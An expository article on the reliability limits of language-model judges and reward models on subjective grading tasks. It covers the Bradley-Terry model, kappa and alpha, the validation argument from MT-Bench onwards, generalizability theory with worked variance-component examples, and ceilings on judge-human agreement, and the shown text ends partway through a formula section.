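# Reliability limits of model judges and reward models on subjective tasks

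## Model judges, reward models and the measurement of agreement

A model judge is a language model prompted to grade text such as an essay, a summary or a chatbot's answer. It returns a score, a label, or a verdict on which of two answers is better. A reward model scores another model's outputs during training, which pushes that model towards higher-scoring outputs. Developers use both because human grading is slow and costly. Both are hard to check on many grading tasks because competent people disagree, so there is no answer key. The usual substitute is to measure how often the judge agrees with people, but that figure depends on the people as well as on the judge.

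### What judges and reward models do

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described two basic formats for a judge, and a third that adds a reference solution for questions such as mathematics. In pairwise comparison, the judge is given a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer, say from 1 to 10. Pairwise comparison requires many judgments when many systems compete, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Single-answer grading requires fewer, but it can miss small differences, and its scores may shift when the developer changes the judge model. In every format, the thing graded (one essay, or one pair of answers) is an item, and the person or model that grades it is a rater.

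Engineers usually build a reward model by taking a language model and adding a small output layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair marked with the response that a person preferred. To get from scores to preferences, the standard recipe, which Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, uses the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

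$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 4.2 means little by itself.

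The formula also assumes that each answer has one underlying strength and that people disagree only because their choices are noisy readings of it. If seven in ten labellers prefer A to B, the best-fitting lead for A is about 0.85 points, whether all ten were wavering or seven firmly preferred A and three firmly preferred B.

### When a task is subjective

A grading task is subjective when competent people, given the same instructions, can reasonably give different answers. For example, in *EUDAIMONIA*, a benchmark of chatbots' social behaviour, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked annotators whether a reply used "intentional human speech", meaning casual phrasing designed to seem human rather than to help communication. The answer depends largely on what the annotator thinks a word like "hmm" is for. Two annotators who read the same reply agreed in 75% of cases.

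In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), all doctoral students with training in political science, separately applied the same written instructions to 100 texts and marked whether each used emotive rhetoric. On average, any two of them agreed on 53% of the texts, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. They agreed on 99% of texts when marking whether each contained negative campaigning, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low agreement on emotive rhetoric.

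### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to read and easy to inflate, because two raters who both use one label most of the time will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if each rater kept their own mix of labels but handed them out at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Suppose a person and a judge each label 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe:

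| | Person: safe | Person: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: safe** | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| **Judge: unsafe** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The judge and the person agree on 92% of the answers. Chance alone would give 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or about 89%, so kappa is only 0.29. Kappa is the less misleading figure here because, as the table shows, the judge caught only two of the six answers that the person found unsafe. A judge that called everything safe would reach 94% agreement but have a kappa of zero.

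Real data can be more lopsided. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), three expert raters agreed 99.0% of the time on one label but had a mean kappa of 0.17, because the label applied to 99.3% of the cases. Statisticians have known this effect as the kappa paradox since 1990. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) explains that when one category dominates, expected agreement comes close to observed agreement, so small changes in either swing kappa widely. In the table above, kappa would rise from 0.29 to 0.42 if the person also flagged just one of the answers that only the judge had flagged. A low kappa on a rare label therefore often means that the sample has too few cases to show how well the raters agree.

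Quadratic-weighted kappa is the version of kappa for ordered scales. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the judge and experts gave the same five-level score on 66.7% of items, yet weighted kappa was 0.84 because near misses lower it only slightly.

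Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so a value of 1 means perfect agreement. It is interpreted much like kappa but also works with more than two raters and with numerical scales. Nakamura and colleagues used it to show that unclear instructions cause some of the disagreement between raters. When they gave one task clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, alpha among the three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

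Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is unaffected by severity, a rater's tendency to score everything lower or higher than others do. A judge that marks every essay one point below the teacher has a correlation of 1 with the teacher but never gives the same mark. Rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, is also unaffected by severity. Huang and colleagues had three judge models check the same replies from 26 chatbots for violations of a code of conduct. The judges' rankings of the chatbots correlated at 0.96 or above, but one judge, GPT-5.4, reported violation rates 2.1 to 12.8 percentage points higher than another, Claude Opus 4.6. This difference hardly matters for choosing the best chatbot, but if chatbots had to keep their violation rate under 30%, some would pass with one judge and fail with the other.

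### Reliability and validity

These statistics all mainly concern reliability, the degree to which other raters, or the same rater on another occasion, would reproduce a set of scores. Highly reliable scores can still measure the wrong thing, so reliability does not establish validity, the degree to which evidence supports how people interpret and use the scores.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and found a clear case of one whose verdicts were consistent but depended partly on the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, reproduced its own verdicts almost perfectly across repeated runs, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. But when shown every pair of answers in both orders, it chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time, whereas a judge unaffected by order would choose each position half the time.

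Repeatability and validity can also conflict when someone writes the grading instructions. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a rule such as counting a keyword is easy to replicate but usually fails to capture the concept the researcher wanted to measure. Agreement with people is better evidence of validity than repeatability is, but only to the extent that the people's own scores measure the right thing.

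### The usual validation

Researchers who want a judge to grade thousands of items tend to draw a sample and collect a few human ratings per item, which they often pool into one reference label by averaging or majority vote. They then report judge-human agreement beside human-human agreement and, if the two figures are close, conclude that the judge can replace human raters. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* makes the typical argument that agreement comparable to that among the experts "supports using the judges to score the benchmark at scale". The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) lists percent agreement, kappa and correlation as widely reported measures in its field.

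A model judge can agree with a human about as well as two humans agree with each other, as measured by kappa, and still often miss the labels on which both humans agree. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 between judge and human and 0.54 between two humans on one four-way label. On the items where the two humans agreed, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time.

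The current argument for using model judges goes back largely to Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six chatbots. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes comparing pairs of answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the pairs too. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. In their abstract, Zheng and colleagues described this as "the same level of agreement between humans", and researchers have used the comparison to justify model judges ever since.

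Those two figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. These make up roughly a third of the comparisons, and are presumably the harder ones. When all comparisons are counted, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, while random voting would give 33%. GPT-4 still matches the human rate of agreement, but the lower figures are a much weaker justification for relying on it as a judge.

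In the spring of 2026, Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges on MT-Bench, and the best matched the human labels 85.1% of the time, excluding human ties. Their protocol differs in detail from the original, but agreement seems to have barely changed in nearly three years, even though the models are much stronger. The same judges had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, but between 0.27 and 0.88 on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct. This suggests that something in the MT-Bench labels limits agreement, whichever model is judging.

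The correction for chance is too small to explain the drop from 85% agreement to a kappa near 0.48, although Norman and colleagues attribute the drop to it. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The two statistics probably cover different items, since the percent agreement excludes human ties and the kappa appears to include them. If so, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement with ties counted, almost the same as GPT-4's agreement in 2023.

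EUDAIMONIA is a current example of the same argument, and a more careful one than most. The benchmark tests whether chatbots encourage harmful intimacy, dependence or prolonged use, and Claude Opus 4.6 judges whether each reply breaks a given rule. To check the judge, Huang and colleagues had six annotators from their own research group label 90 replies, with two annotators per reply. The judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. The annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. Huang and colleagues concluded that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

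The gap of 0.05 is small compared with the variation among the people. The three pairs of annotators had kappas of 0.63, 0.70 and 0.93, each from only 30 replies, so a different choice of annotators could easily have reversed the order. The judge did worse in a second study, which used 180 new replies spread evenly over nine rules. Its kappa with people was 0.65, against 0.73 among people. GPT-5.4 reached 0.44 as the judge. The average also hid the judges' poor performance on one rule, whether a reply flattered the user. Two people agreed on this 90% of the time, while none of the three judges Huang and colleagues tried agreed with people more than 70% of the time.

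Human-human agreement is a natural comparison but not an upper bound, because a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, for instance by siding with the majority on every item. Zheng and colleagues calculated a bound in an appendix. The majority vote of their labellers agreed with individual labellers 90% of the time without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4's 85% without ties was close to that bound, while its 66% with ties was 15 points below it. The 0.76 among EUDAIMONIA's annotators is not a bound of this kind, and without one it is hard to say whether a kappa of 0.71 is good or poor.

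## How generalizability theory divides the variance in ratings

An agreement statistic such as kappa combines all disagreement between raters into one number. Two people may score an essay differently because one is harsher, because they value different things in writing, or because one was tired. Averaging over more raters reduces the effect of all three, while asking the same person to score the essay again reduces only the last. Generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, estimates how much each cause contributes and predicts how reliable scores would be under a different rating procedure.

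### From one error term to several

Classical test theory, the older approach, treats an observed score as a true score plus a single random error. What counts as error depends on how the data were collected. Correlating two raters' scores counts differences between the raters as error, while correlating one rater's scores from two days counts changes over time. The two correlations can differ greatly, and a model with one error term cannot account for the difference.

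Lee Cronbach, N. Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser published an alternative with several error terms in 1963. In 1972, they and H. Nanda expanded it into a book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Most researchers date the theory from that book, according to *Generalizability Theory References* (Brennan and Liao, 2020), a bibliography of more than 300 works. Brennan also wrote a later book on the theory, *Generalizability Theory* (2001).

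### Items, facets and the universe score

The object of measurement is whatever the researcher wants to distinguish using the scores. For a judge that grades essays, it is the essay, or more generally the item. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the rater, the occasion or the wording of a judge's prompt. The object of measurement depends on how the scores are used. On a chatbot leaderboard, it is the chatbot, and the questions the chatbots answer become a facet because other questions might have produced a different ranking.

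The researcher decides which conditions are acceptable substitutes for one another. In Brennan's *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (1992), one investigator would accept any college instructor with a PhD in English as an essay rater, while another might want high school teachers. Both choices are legitimate, but a reliability figure for the instructors may not hold for the teachers.

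An item's universe score is its average over all the raters and occasions that the researcher would accept. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) quotes the 1972 book's definition as something like "the person's mean score over all acceptable observations". The universe score replaces the true score of classical theory, and the new name is useful on subjective tasks, where the average may not match any rater's opinion. For example, if half of the acceptable raters consistently give a joke 1 out of 5 and the other half consistently give it 5, its universe score is 3.

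In a crossed design every rater scores every item, while in a nested design each item has its own raters, as often happens when crowd workers each label a small batch. Crossed designs let the researcher separate more sources of disagreement. The rater facet is random if the raters stand in for a larger pool, and fixed if the researcher wants to draw conclusions only about these raters. At least one facet has to be random, because if all were fixed there would be nothing to generalize over and the error would be zero by definition.

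### What each variance component means

When every rater $r$ scores every item $i$ on every occasion $o$, the theory writes each score as a grand mean plus seven effects:

$$X_{iro} = \mu + \nu_i + \nu_r + \nu_o + \nu_{ir} + \nu_{io} + \nu_{ro} + \nu_{iro,e}$$

The effects are uncorrelated, so the variance of single scores is the sum of seven variance components. The last column of the table gives values for an invented grading task, in squared scale points. The values add up to 1.00, so each is also a share of the total variance.

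| Component | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item, $\sigma^2_i$ | Some items have higher universe scores than others | 0.40 |
| Rater, $\sigma^2_r$ | Some raters are harsher overall | 0.10 |
| Occasion, $\sigma^2_o$ | All raters score higher on some occasions | 0 |
| Item-by-rater, $\sigma^2_{ir}$ | Raters consistently order the items differently | 0.30 |
| Item-by-occasion, $\sigma^2_{io}$ | An item does better with all raters on some occasions | 0 |
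| Rater-by-occasion, $\sigma^2_{ro}$ | A rater is harsher on some occasions | 0 |
| Residual, $\sigma^2_{iro,e}$ | Momentary noise and anything the model leaves out | 0.20 |

The item-by-rater component reflects the subjectivity that persists when raters score the same items again. A teacher who values original ideas and a teacher who values clean grammar will disagree about the same essays every time they read them. When raters are random, the theory counts this disagreement as error because the scores are meant to estimate the average over raters, even though neither teacher has necessarily made a mistake. A developer who wanted to predict one teacher's marks would treat that teacher's tastes as part of the signal.

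### Why one rating per rater and item is not enough

Suppose a rater gives an essay two points more than her usual severity and the essay's average would predict. She may love the essay, or she may have misread it. If she scores it only once, there is no way to tell which from the data, and the analysis combines the item-by-rater component and the residual into one component, which would be 0.50 in the example. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes the same problem for questions with right and wrong answers, where a model's particular strength on a question can't be distinguished from a lucky guess if it attempts the question only once.

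Averaging over more raters shrinks the merged 0.50 whether it consists of taste, noise or both, because each new rater brings different tastes and new noise. The split matters when one rater scores the same items repeatedly. If the whole 0.50 were noise, five scores from one rater would rank the items as reliably as single scores from five raters, but if it were all taste, the four extra scores would add nothing. Estimating the split requires having the same people rate the same items twice.

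When all ratings are collected on one occasion, the item component includes any item-by-occasion variance, which makes the scores look more reliable than they are.

### Estimating the components

A generalizability study, or G-study, collects ratings and estimates the components from them. The traditional method is analysis of variance. For $n_i$ items and $n_r$ raters with one rating each, the researcher calculates three mean squares. The item mean square is $n_r$ times the variance of the items' average scores, and the rater mean square is $n_i$ times the variance of the raters' average scores. The residual mean square measures the variation that remains after subtracting both sets of averages. Their expected values are

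$$E[MS_i] = \sigma^2_{ir,e} + n_r\sigma^2_i, \qquad E[MS_r] = \sigma^2_{ir,e} + n_i\sigma^2_r, \qquad E[MS_{res}] = \sigma^2_{ir,e}$$

where $\sigma^2_{ir,e}$ is the merged component. The averages contain some leftover noise, which is why it appears in all three expressions. To estimate the components, the researcher sets the observed mean squares equal to these expressions and solves for the variances. With 100 items and five raters, the example would give mean squares of about 2.50 for items, 10.50 for raters and 0.50 for the residual. The item component is then (2.50 − 0.50) / 5 = 0.40, and the rater component is (10.50 − 0.50) / 100 = 0.10. If the raters also score everything on a second occasion, a further mean square separates the item-by-rater component from the residual.

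Because the method subtracts one noisy quantity from another, it can give an impossible negative estimate of a variance. Cronbach and his co-authors suggested replacing such an estimate with zero. Shavelson and Webb, who call the estimation of variance components the theory's "Achilles heel", accept this as reasonable but point out that it biases the results and amounts to admitting that the original model was wrong.

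Many researchers now estimate the variances with a linear mixed model instead of analysis of variance. They treat each effect as a random draw from a distribution and find the variances that make the observed scores most probable. With complete data the estimates usually match those from analysis of variance, and the method also works with missing ratings. Bayesian versions keep every variance above zero and give a range of plausible values for each.

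### Relative error, absolute error and the two coefficients

A decision study, or D-study, uses the estimated components to project how reliable average scores would be with other numbers of raters and occasions. It needs no new ratings. For a crossed design with $n'_r$ raters who each score every item on $n'_o$ occasions, the relative error variance is

$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{ir}}{n'_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{io}}{n'_o} + \frac{\sigma^2_{iro,e}}{n'_r n'_o}$$

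It contains everything that can change the order of the items. Absolute error also includes whatever moves all the scores up or down together:

$$\sigma^2_\Delta = \sigma^2_\delta + \frac{\sigma^2_r}{n'_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_o}{n'_o} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ro}}{n'_r n'_o}$$

Each kind of error has its own coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1. The generalizability coefficient uses relative error and the dependability coefficient uses absolute error:

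$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_\delta}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_\Delta}$$

With the example's components, the projections are as follows.

| Design | Relative error | Absolute error | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, once | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| One rater, five times | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Five raters, once each | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
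| Ten raters, once each | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Five ratings per item raise the generalizability coefficient from 0.44 to 0.80 if they come from five people, but only to 0.54 if they come from one. Even if one rater scored every item a thousand times, the coefficient would stay just below 0.40 / 0.70, or 0.57, because averaging her ratings would not remove the effect of her tastes. The classical Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.80 in both cases because it accounts for the number of ratings but not for who gave them. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, explains that the formula generally fails with two or more random facets because it divides all the error by the number of ratings.

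The generalizability coefficient is appropriate when only the order of the items matters, as when a developer picks the best of several answers or correlates scores with another measure. If the level of the scores matters, as with a pass mark or a maximum violation rate, the dependability coefficient is the right choice. Huang and colleagues' judges ranked chatbots almost identically but reported different violation rates, so they would score higher on generalizability than on dependability.

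When a different set of five people rates each item, as in a nested design, an item can rank low simply because its raters were harsh. Rater severity therefore counts as error even for rankings, and the generalizability coefficient in the example drops from 0.80 to 0.77.

In the example, the scores of two randomly chosen raters would correlate at about 0.44, which is the generalizability coefficient for one rating. Quadratic-weighted kappa estimates a similar ratio of variances, as Stanford AIMS Lab notes, but it also penalises differences in severity, so it should be closer to the dependability coefficient of 0.40. The same variance components determine the highest agreement that any judge could reach with these raters.

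Readers can learn little about the size of the errors from a coefficient unless they know how much the items vary. If all the essays in a sample were similar in quality and the item component were 0.10 instead of 0.40, five equally careful raters would have a generalizability coefficient of 0.50 instead of 0.80. Brennan therefore recommends reporting the error variances too. The square root of the absolute error variance is the standard error of a score, which does not depend on how similar the essays are. In the example, it is 0.77 points for one rater and 0.35 for five.

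### Reliability figures that hold a facet fixed

Suppose a researcher has one rater from the example score the same items twice. Her two sets of scores would correlate at (0.40 + 0.30) / 0.90, or 0.78, and the average of five of her scores per item would have a reliability of 0.95. Both figures describe how reliably the scores measure this rater's opinion. As a measure of what raters in general think, the same five-score average has a coefficient of 0.54, because the item-by-rater component then counts as error instead of signal.

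In *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (2000), Brennan analysed a California science assessment in which three raters scored each student on five practical tasks. The variance component for students, the objects of measurement, was 0.298. The student-by-task component was 0.493, meaning that students who did well on one task often did badly on another. The components for rater severity and for raters' differing preferences were all close to zero, presumably because the raters were well trained and had clear scoring rules.

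By Brennan's formulas, two raters' scores on the same single task would correlate at about 0.84, but the generalizability coefficient for a student's science ability, based on one task and one rater, is 0.32. The high correlation shows that the raters judged the same performance in the same way, but most of that performance was specific to the task. A D-study also shows how to divide scoring effort between tasks and raters. Ten tasks with one rater require 10 scores per student and give a coefficient of 0.82, while five tasks with three raters require 15 scores and give 0.73.

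Benchmarks that use model judges can have the same weakness. If three judges agree about which chatbot gave the better answer to each of 50 questions, their agreement is good evidence about those answers, but it doesn't establish whether the chatbots would rank the same way on another 50 questions.

### Applying the method to model judges

For a model judge, the usual facets are the prompt wording, the choice of model and the run. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies generalizability theory to judges that score the appropriateness of requests written by second-language learners of English. All the data are simulated. Kishore chose the variance components, generated scores from them and analysed the scores as a researcher would.

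In the simulation, 120 learners each write to a professor to ask for more time. Three language models score every request from 0 to 5, using four prompts that word the same grading instruction differently, and repeat each scoring five times. This produces 7,200 scores. Prompts and models are crossed with the requests, while runs are nested, because the first run of one model does not correspond to the first run of another.

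Krippendorff's alpha between repeated runs of a judge measures only run-to-run error. It holds the prompt and the model fixed, so it counts a model's stable peculiarities as signal. Across the twelve combinations of prompt and model, this alpha was 0.91 to 0.94, with a median of 0.93. When prompts and models were counted as sources of error, a single score had a generalizability coefficient of 0.74 and a dependability coefficient of 0.67. Differences in how the models ordered the requests made up 9.5% of the total variance, more than the 6.7% from run-to-run variation.

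Kishore then projected the coefficients for other designs:

| Prompts × models × runs | Scores per request | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Repeating the same prompt and model five times takes five times as many calls and raises reliability by only 0.04. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, would not help much either, because it makes runs more alike but leaves the differences between prompts and models in place. Kishore recommends spreading the scores over both prompts and models, but in these data most of the benefit comes from the models. By the same formula, four models with one wording would reach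 0.89, marginally better than two wordings with two models. The balance could be different with real judges, because it depends entirely on the variance components, and Kishore made these up for the illustration.

Whether to treat the models as random or fixed depends on the claim. If the three models represent capable language models in general, they are random, and the 4 × 3 × 1 design has a generalizability coefficient of 0.93. If the researcher is interested only in ratings from these three models, they are fixed, and the coefficient rises to 0.98. A laboratory that always uses the same three judges on its own benchmark could reasonably report the higher figure, as long as the companies behind the models do not change them. A paper that draws conclusions about how language models judge politeness would need to report the lower one.

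Neither figure shows that the judges measure appropriateness. Kishore built a bias towards longer requests into the simulated judges but not into the three simulated human raters. The judges' combined scores still correlated at 0.88 with the average human score and met the usual benchmarks for automated scoring. Only a separate check revealed the bias. For each standard deviation of extra length, about ten words, the judges' scores rose by 0.23 points relative to the human scores. All the models and prompts shared this preference, so the analysis counted it as real variation between requests, which raises the generalizability coefficient.

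### Limits of the method

The formulas treat the steps between scores as equal, so going from 1 to 2 means the same as going from 4 to 5. Stanford AIMS Lab considers this usually defensible for scales with at least five roughly evenly spaced categories. For other scales, a researcher can assume that each item has an underlying quality on a continuous scale and estimate the points at which raters switch from one category to the next. With yes-or-no labels, the amount of noise also depends on the item. If a response has a 50% chance of being labelled unsafe each time, the variance of a single label is 0.25, but at 95% it is below 0.05. A single residual component for the whole dataset averages over both kinds of item.

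A larger practical problem is that most studies use few raters, prompts or models, which can make the variance estimates imprecise. In Kishore's simulation, the estimated component for model severity was 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136, more than 50 times the estimate. The interval for prompt severity ran from 0.016 to 0.996. These two components affect dependability but not generalizability, so the generalizability coefficient of 0.74 is less uncertain than the dependability coefficient of 0.67. The interval for the response-by-model component was much narrower, from 0.126 to 0.191, but it assumes that the disagreements among three models are typical of models in general.

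Kishore suggests writing six to ten versions of the prompt, since they are easy to write, and treating models as fixed when only a few are available. Adding facets makes the design more complex, and Shavelson and Webb warn that the estimates generally become less stable as complexity increases. They also warn that the estimate for the object of measurement, on which both coefficients depend, tends to be less stable than the estimates for error.

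The components are also averages over all items. An item-by-rater component of 0.30 could come from mild differences of taste on every essay, or from strong disagreement on a tenth of them and none on the rest. The D-study would give the same results in both cases, but a developer would probably want to handle the disputed tenth separately.

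## The highest agreement a judge can reach

Part of every human score depends on who gave it and on what day. A judge that reads only the essay cannot predict that part, so even a perfect judge will not fully agree with people. Before testing any judges, a researcher can use the variance components of a set of human scores to calculate the highest correlation that a judge could reach with those scores.

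### From Spearman's correction to a ceiling

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman described how random error in scores weakens the correlation between them. A retrospective by the PMC Lab credits his paper with laying out correlation, reliability and the correction for unreliability in simple terms. If the errors in two sets of scores, $X$ and $Y$, are independent, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\text{rel}_X \times \text{rel}_Y}$$

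where $\text{rel}$ is the reliability of each set. Statisticians call this weakening attenuation. Suppose a judge's scores have a reliability of 0.90, the human scores have a reliability of 0.60, and the two would correlate at 0.80 without any error. The researcher will observe a correlation of about 0.59. Dividing 0.59 by the square root in the formula recovers the 0.80, and this division is Spearman's correction for attenuation. It helps to distinguish a correlation that is low because of measurement error from one that is low because the scores are unrelated. However, Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, warns that the correction does not improve the measures or their predictive power.

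If a judge has no errors of its own and tracks the underlying value perfectly, $r_{\text{true}}$ and $\text{rel}_X$ are both 1. The formula then reduces to $\sqrt{\text{rel}_Y}$, the square root of the reliability of the human scores.

To prove that no other judge could do better, let $Y$ be the pooled label of an item $X$, and let $m(X)$ be the label's expected value given the item. This is the average label that the item would receive if many similar panels rated it. Cumlin (2026), in *RHO-PERFECT*, starts from the standard result that $m(X)$ has the smallest mean squared error of any predictor. It also has the highest correlation with $Y$. The leftover part, $Y - m(X)$, averages zero for every item, so it is uncorrelated with anything a judge could work out from the item. For any judge that gives scores $f(X)$, it follows that

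$$\text{Corr}(f, Y) = \text{Corr}(f, m) \times \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(m)}{\text{Var}(Y)}}$$

The first factor cannot exceed 1, so the correlation cannot exceed the second factor. The fraction under the root is the labels' reliability, the share of their variance that comes from the items. Random variation between a judge's runs lowers its correlation further.

In the invented grading task from the previous section, the variance components were 0.40 for items, 0.30 for item-by-rater and 0.20 for the residual. Rater severity does not affect these correlations if the same people score every item.

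| Comparison | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, one rating each | 0.40 / 0.90 | 0.44 |
| One person and the mean of five others | √(0.44 × 0.80) | 0.60 |
| Perfect judge and one person's rating | √0.44 | 0.67 |
| Perfect judge that knows a rater's tastes, and her rating | √(0.70 / 0.90) | 0.88 |
| Perfect judge and the mean of five people | √0.80 | 0.89 |

The 0.67 and the 0.88 both describe agreement with a single rating. The 0.88 is higher because a judge tailored to one rater's tastes can also predict the item-by-rater part of her scores. A grader built for one teacher therefore has a higher ceiling than one built for teachers in general, even if both are tested on the same marks.

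### Why a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other

Two people in the example correlate at only 0.44, well below the 0.67 that a perfect judge would reach with either of them. This is because both people's scores contain personal taste and momentary noise, while a perfect judge's scores contain neither. Under these assumptions, the correlation between two people is exactly the square of the highest correlation a judge can reach with a single rating.

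Researchers have long used human-human agreement as the upper limit on a model's performance. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) tested this belief with simulated yes-or-no labels. Two annotators labelled each case at random, with the same probabilities, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On 100 new cases, the model's average kappa with the annotators was 0.35, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16. The model did better because it always chose the more likely label, whereas the annotators sometimes chose the less likely one.

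The model's advantage grew when the annotators had different thresholds for saying yes, because it learned a threshold between theirs and was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. The advantage shrank, and in some conditions reversed, when the annotators relied on information that the model lacked. Across the simulations, agreement between annotators rose and fell with the model's agreement with them, which may explain why so many people treated the first as a limit on the second.

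Essay scoring has the same problem. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) derives two reference values for datasets in which two people score each essay and the label is the mean or sum of their scores. The first is the square-root ceiling. The second is the agreement expected from a model with as much error as a single human rater, calculated like the 0.60 in the table above. The paper estimates both values for ASAP, which contains school essays on eight topics, and ELLIPSE, which contains essays by English learners scored on six traits. The table below gives averages of quadratic-weighted kappa.

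| | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Two human raters with each other | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| Model as accurate as one human rater | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| BERT, a standard language model trained on scored essays | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger published system | 0.817 | 0.685 |
| Ceiling | 0.926 | 0.816 |

BERT scored above 0.501 on ELLIPSE but was still less accurate than one human rater and far below the ceiling, so 0.501 is not the limit. The stronger systems, which differ between the two datasets, beat the single-rater value on average, although their developers tested them under slightly different conditions.

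For weighted kappa, the ceiling applies only if the judge's scores have the same average and spread as the human labels. The expected value $m(X)$ varies less than the labels do, because the labels also contain noise. In the invented task, a judge that gave every essay its expected score would have a weighted kappa of about 0.62 with one rater, even if it matched her severity. Stretching its scores by half would raise kappa to 0.67 but would also raise its mean squared error from 0.50 to 0.60, so the judge with the highest kappa does not have the smallest errors.

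Comparing a judge with the average of a large panel widens the gap between its agreement with people and people's agreement with one another. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, a 2026 study of model answers to business problems, found that a judge correlated much more strongly with the mean of 16 experts than the experts did with one another. It concluded that the judge follows expert opinion more consistently than single experts follow one another. But averaging the experts' ratings removes most of their noise, which raises the judge's correlation. In the invented task, a judge no better than one person would correlate at 0.64 with the mean of 16 people, who correlate with each other at only 0.44. The fair baseline is each expert's correlation with the mean of the other 15.

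Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, made this comparison with an unusually large panel of about 80 trained raters, who scored the fluency of recorded conversations with Asian learners of English. Pairs of raters had an average correlation of 0.39, and a single rater's correlation with the consensus was 0.62. A scorer that combined measures of speech timing with one language model's fluency judgment reached a correlation of 0.82 with the consensus on 130 of the recordings. It agreed with the consensus better than 81% of the individual raters did. With so many raters, the ceiling was 0.99, so the scorer still had considerable room to improve.

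### Unequal noise and unequal numbers of ratings

The usual reliability formulas assume that every item has the same number of ratings and that people disagree equally about every item. Real datasets often break both assumptions. A popular film may have hundreds of ratings and an obscure one only five, and people may agree about a dull film but not about a strange one.

Cumlin's estimate of the ceiling, called ρ-Perfect, allows for this by calculating the noise separately for each item. If item $i$ has $m_i$ ratings with a sample variance of $s_i^2$, the noise variance of its average rating is $s_i^2 / m_i$. The researcher averages this quantity over all $n$ items and subtracts it from the variance of the average ratings:

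$$\rho\text{-Perfect} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(Y) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i^2 / m_i}{\text{Var}(Y)}}$$

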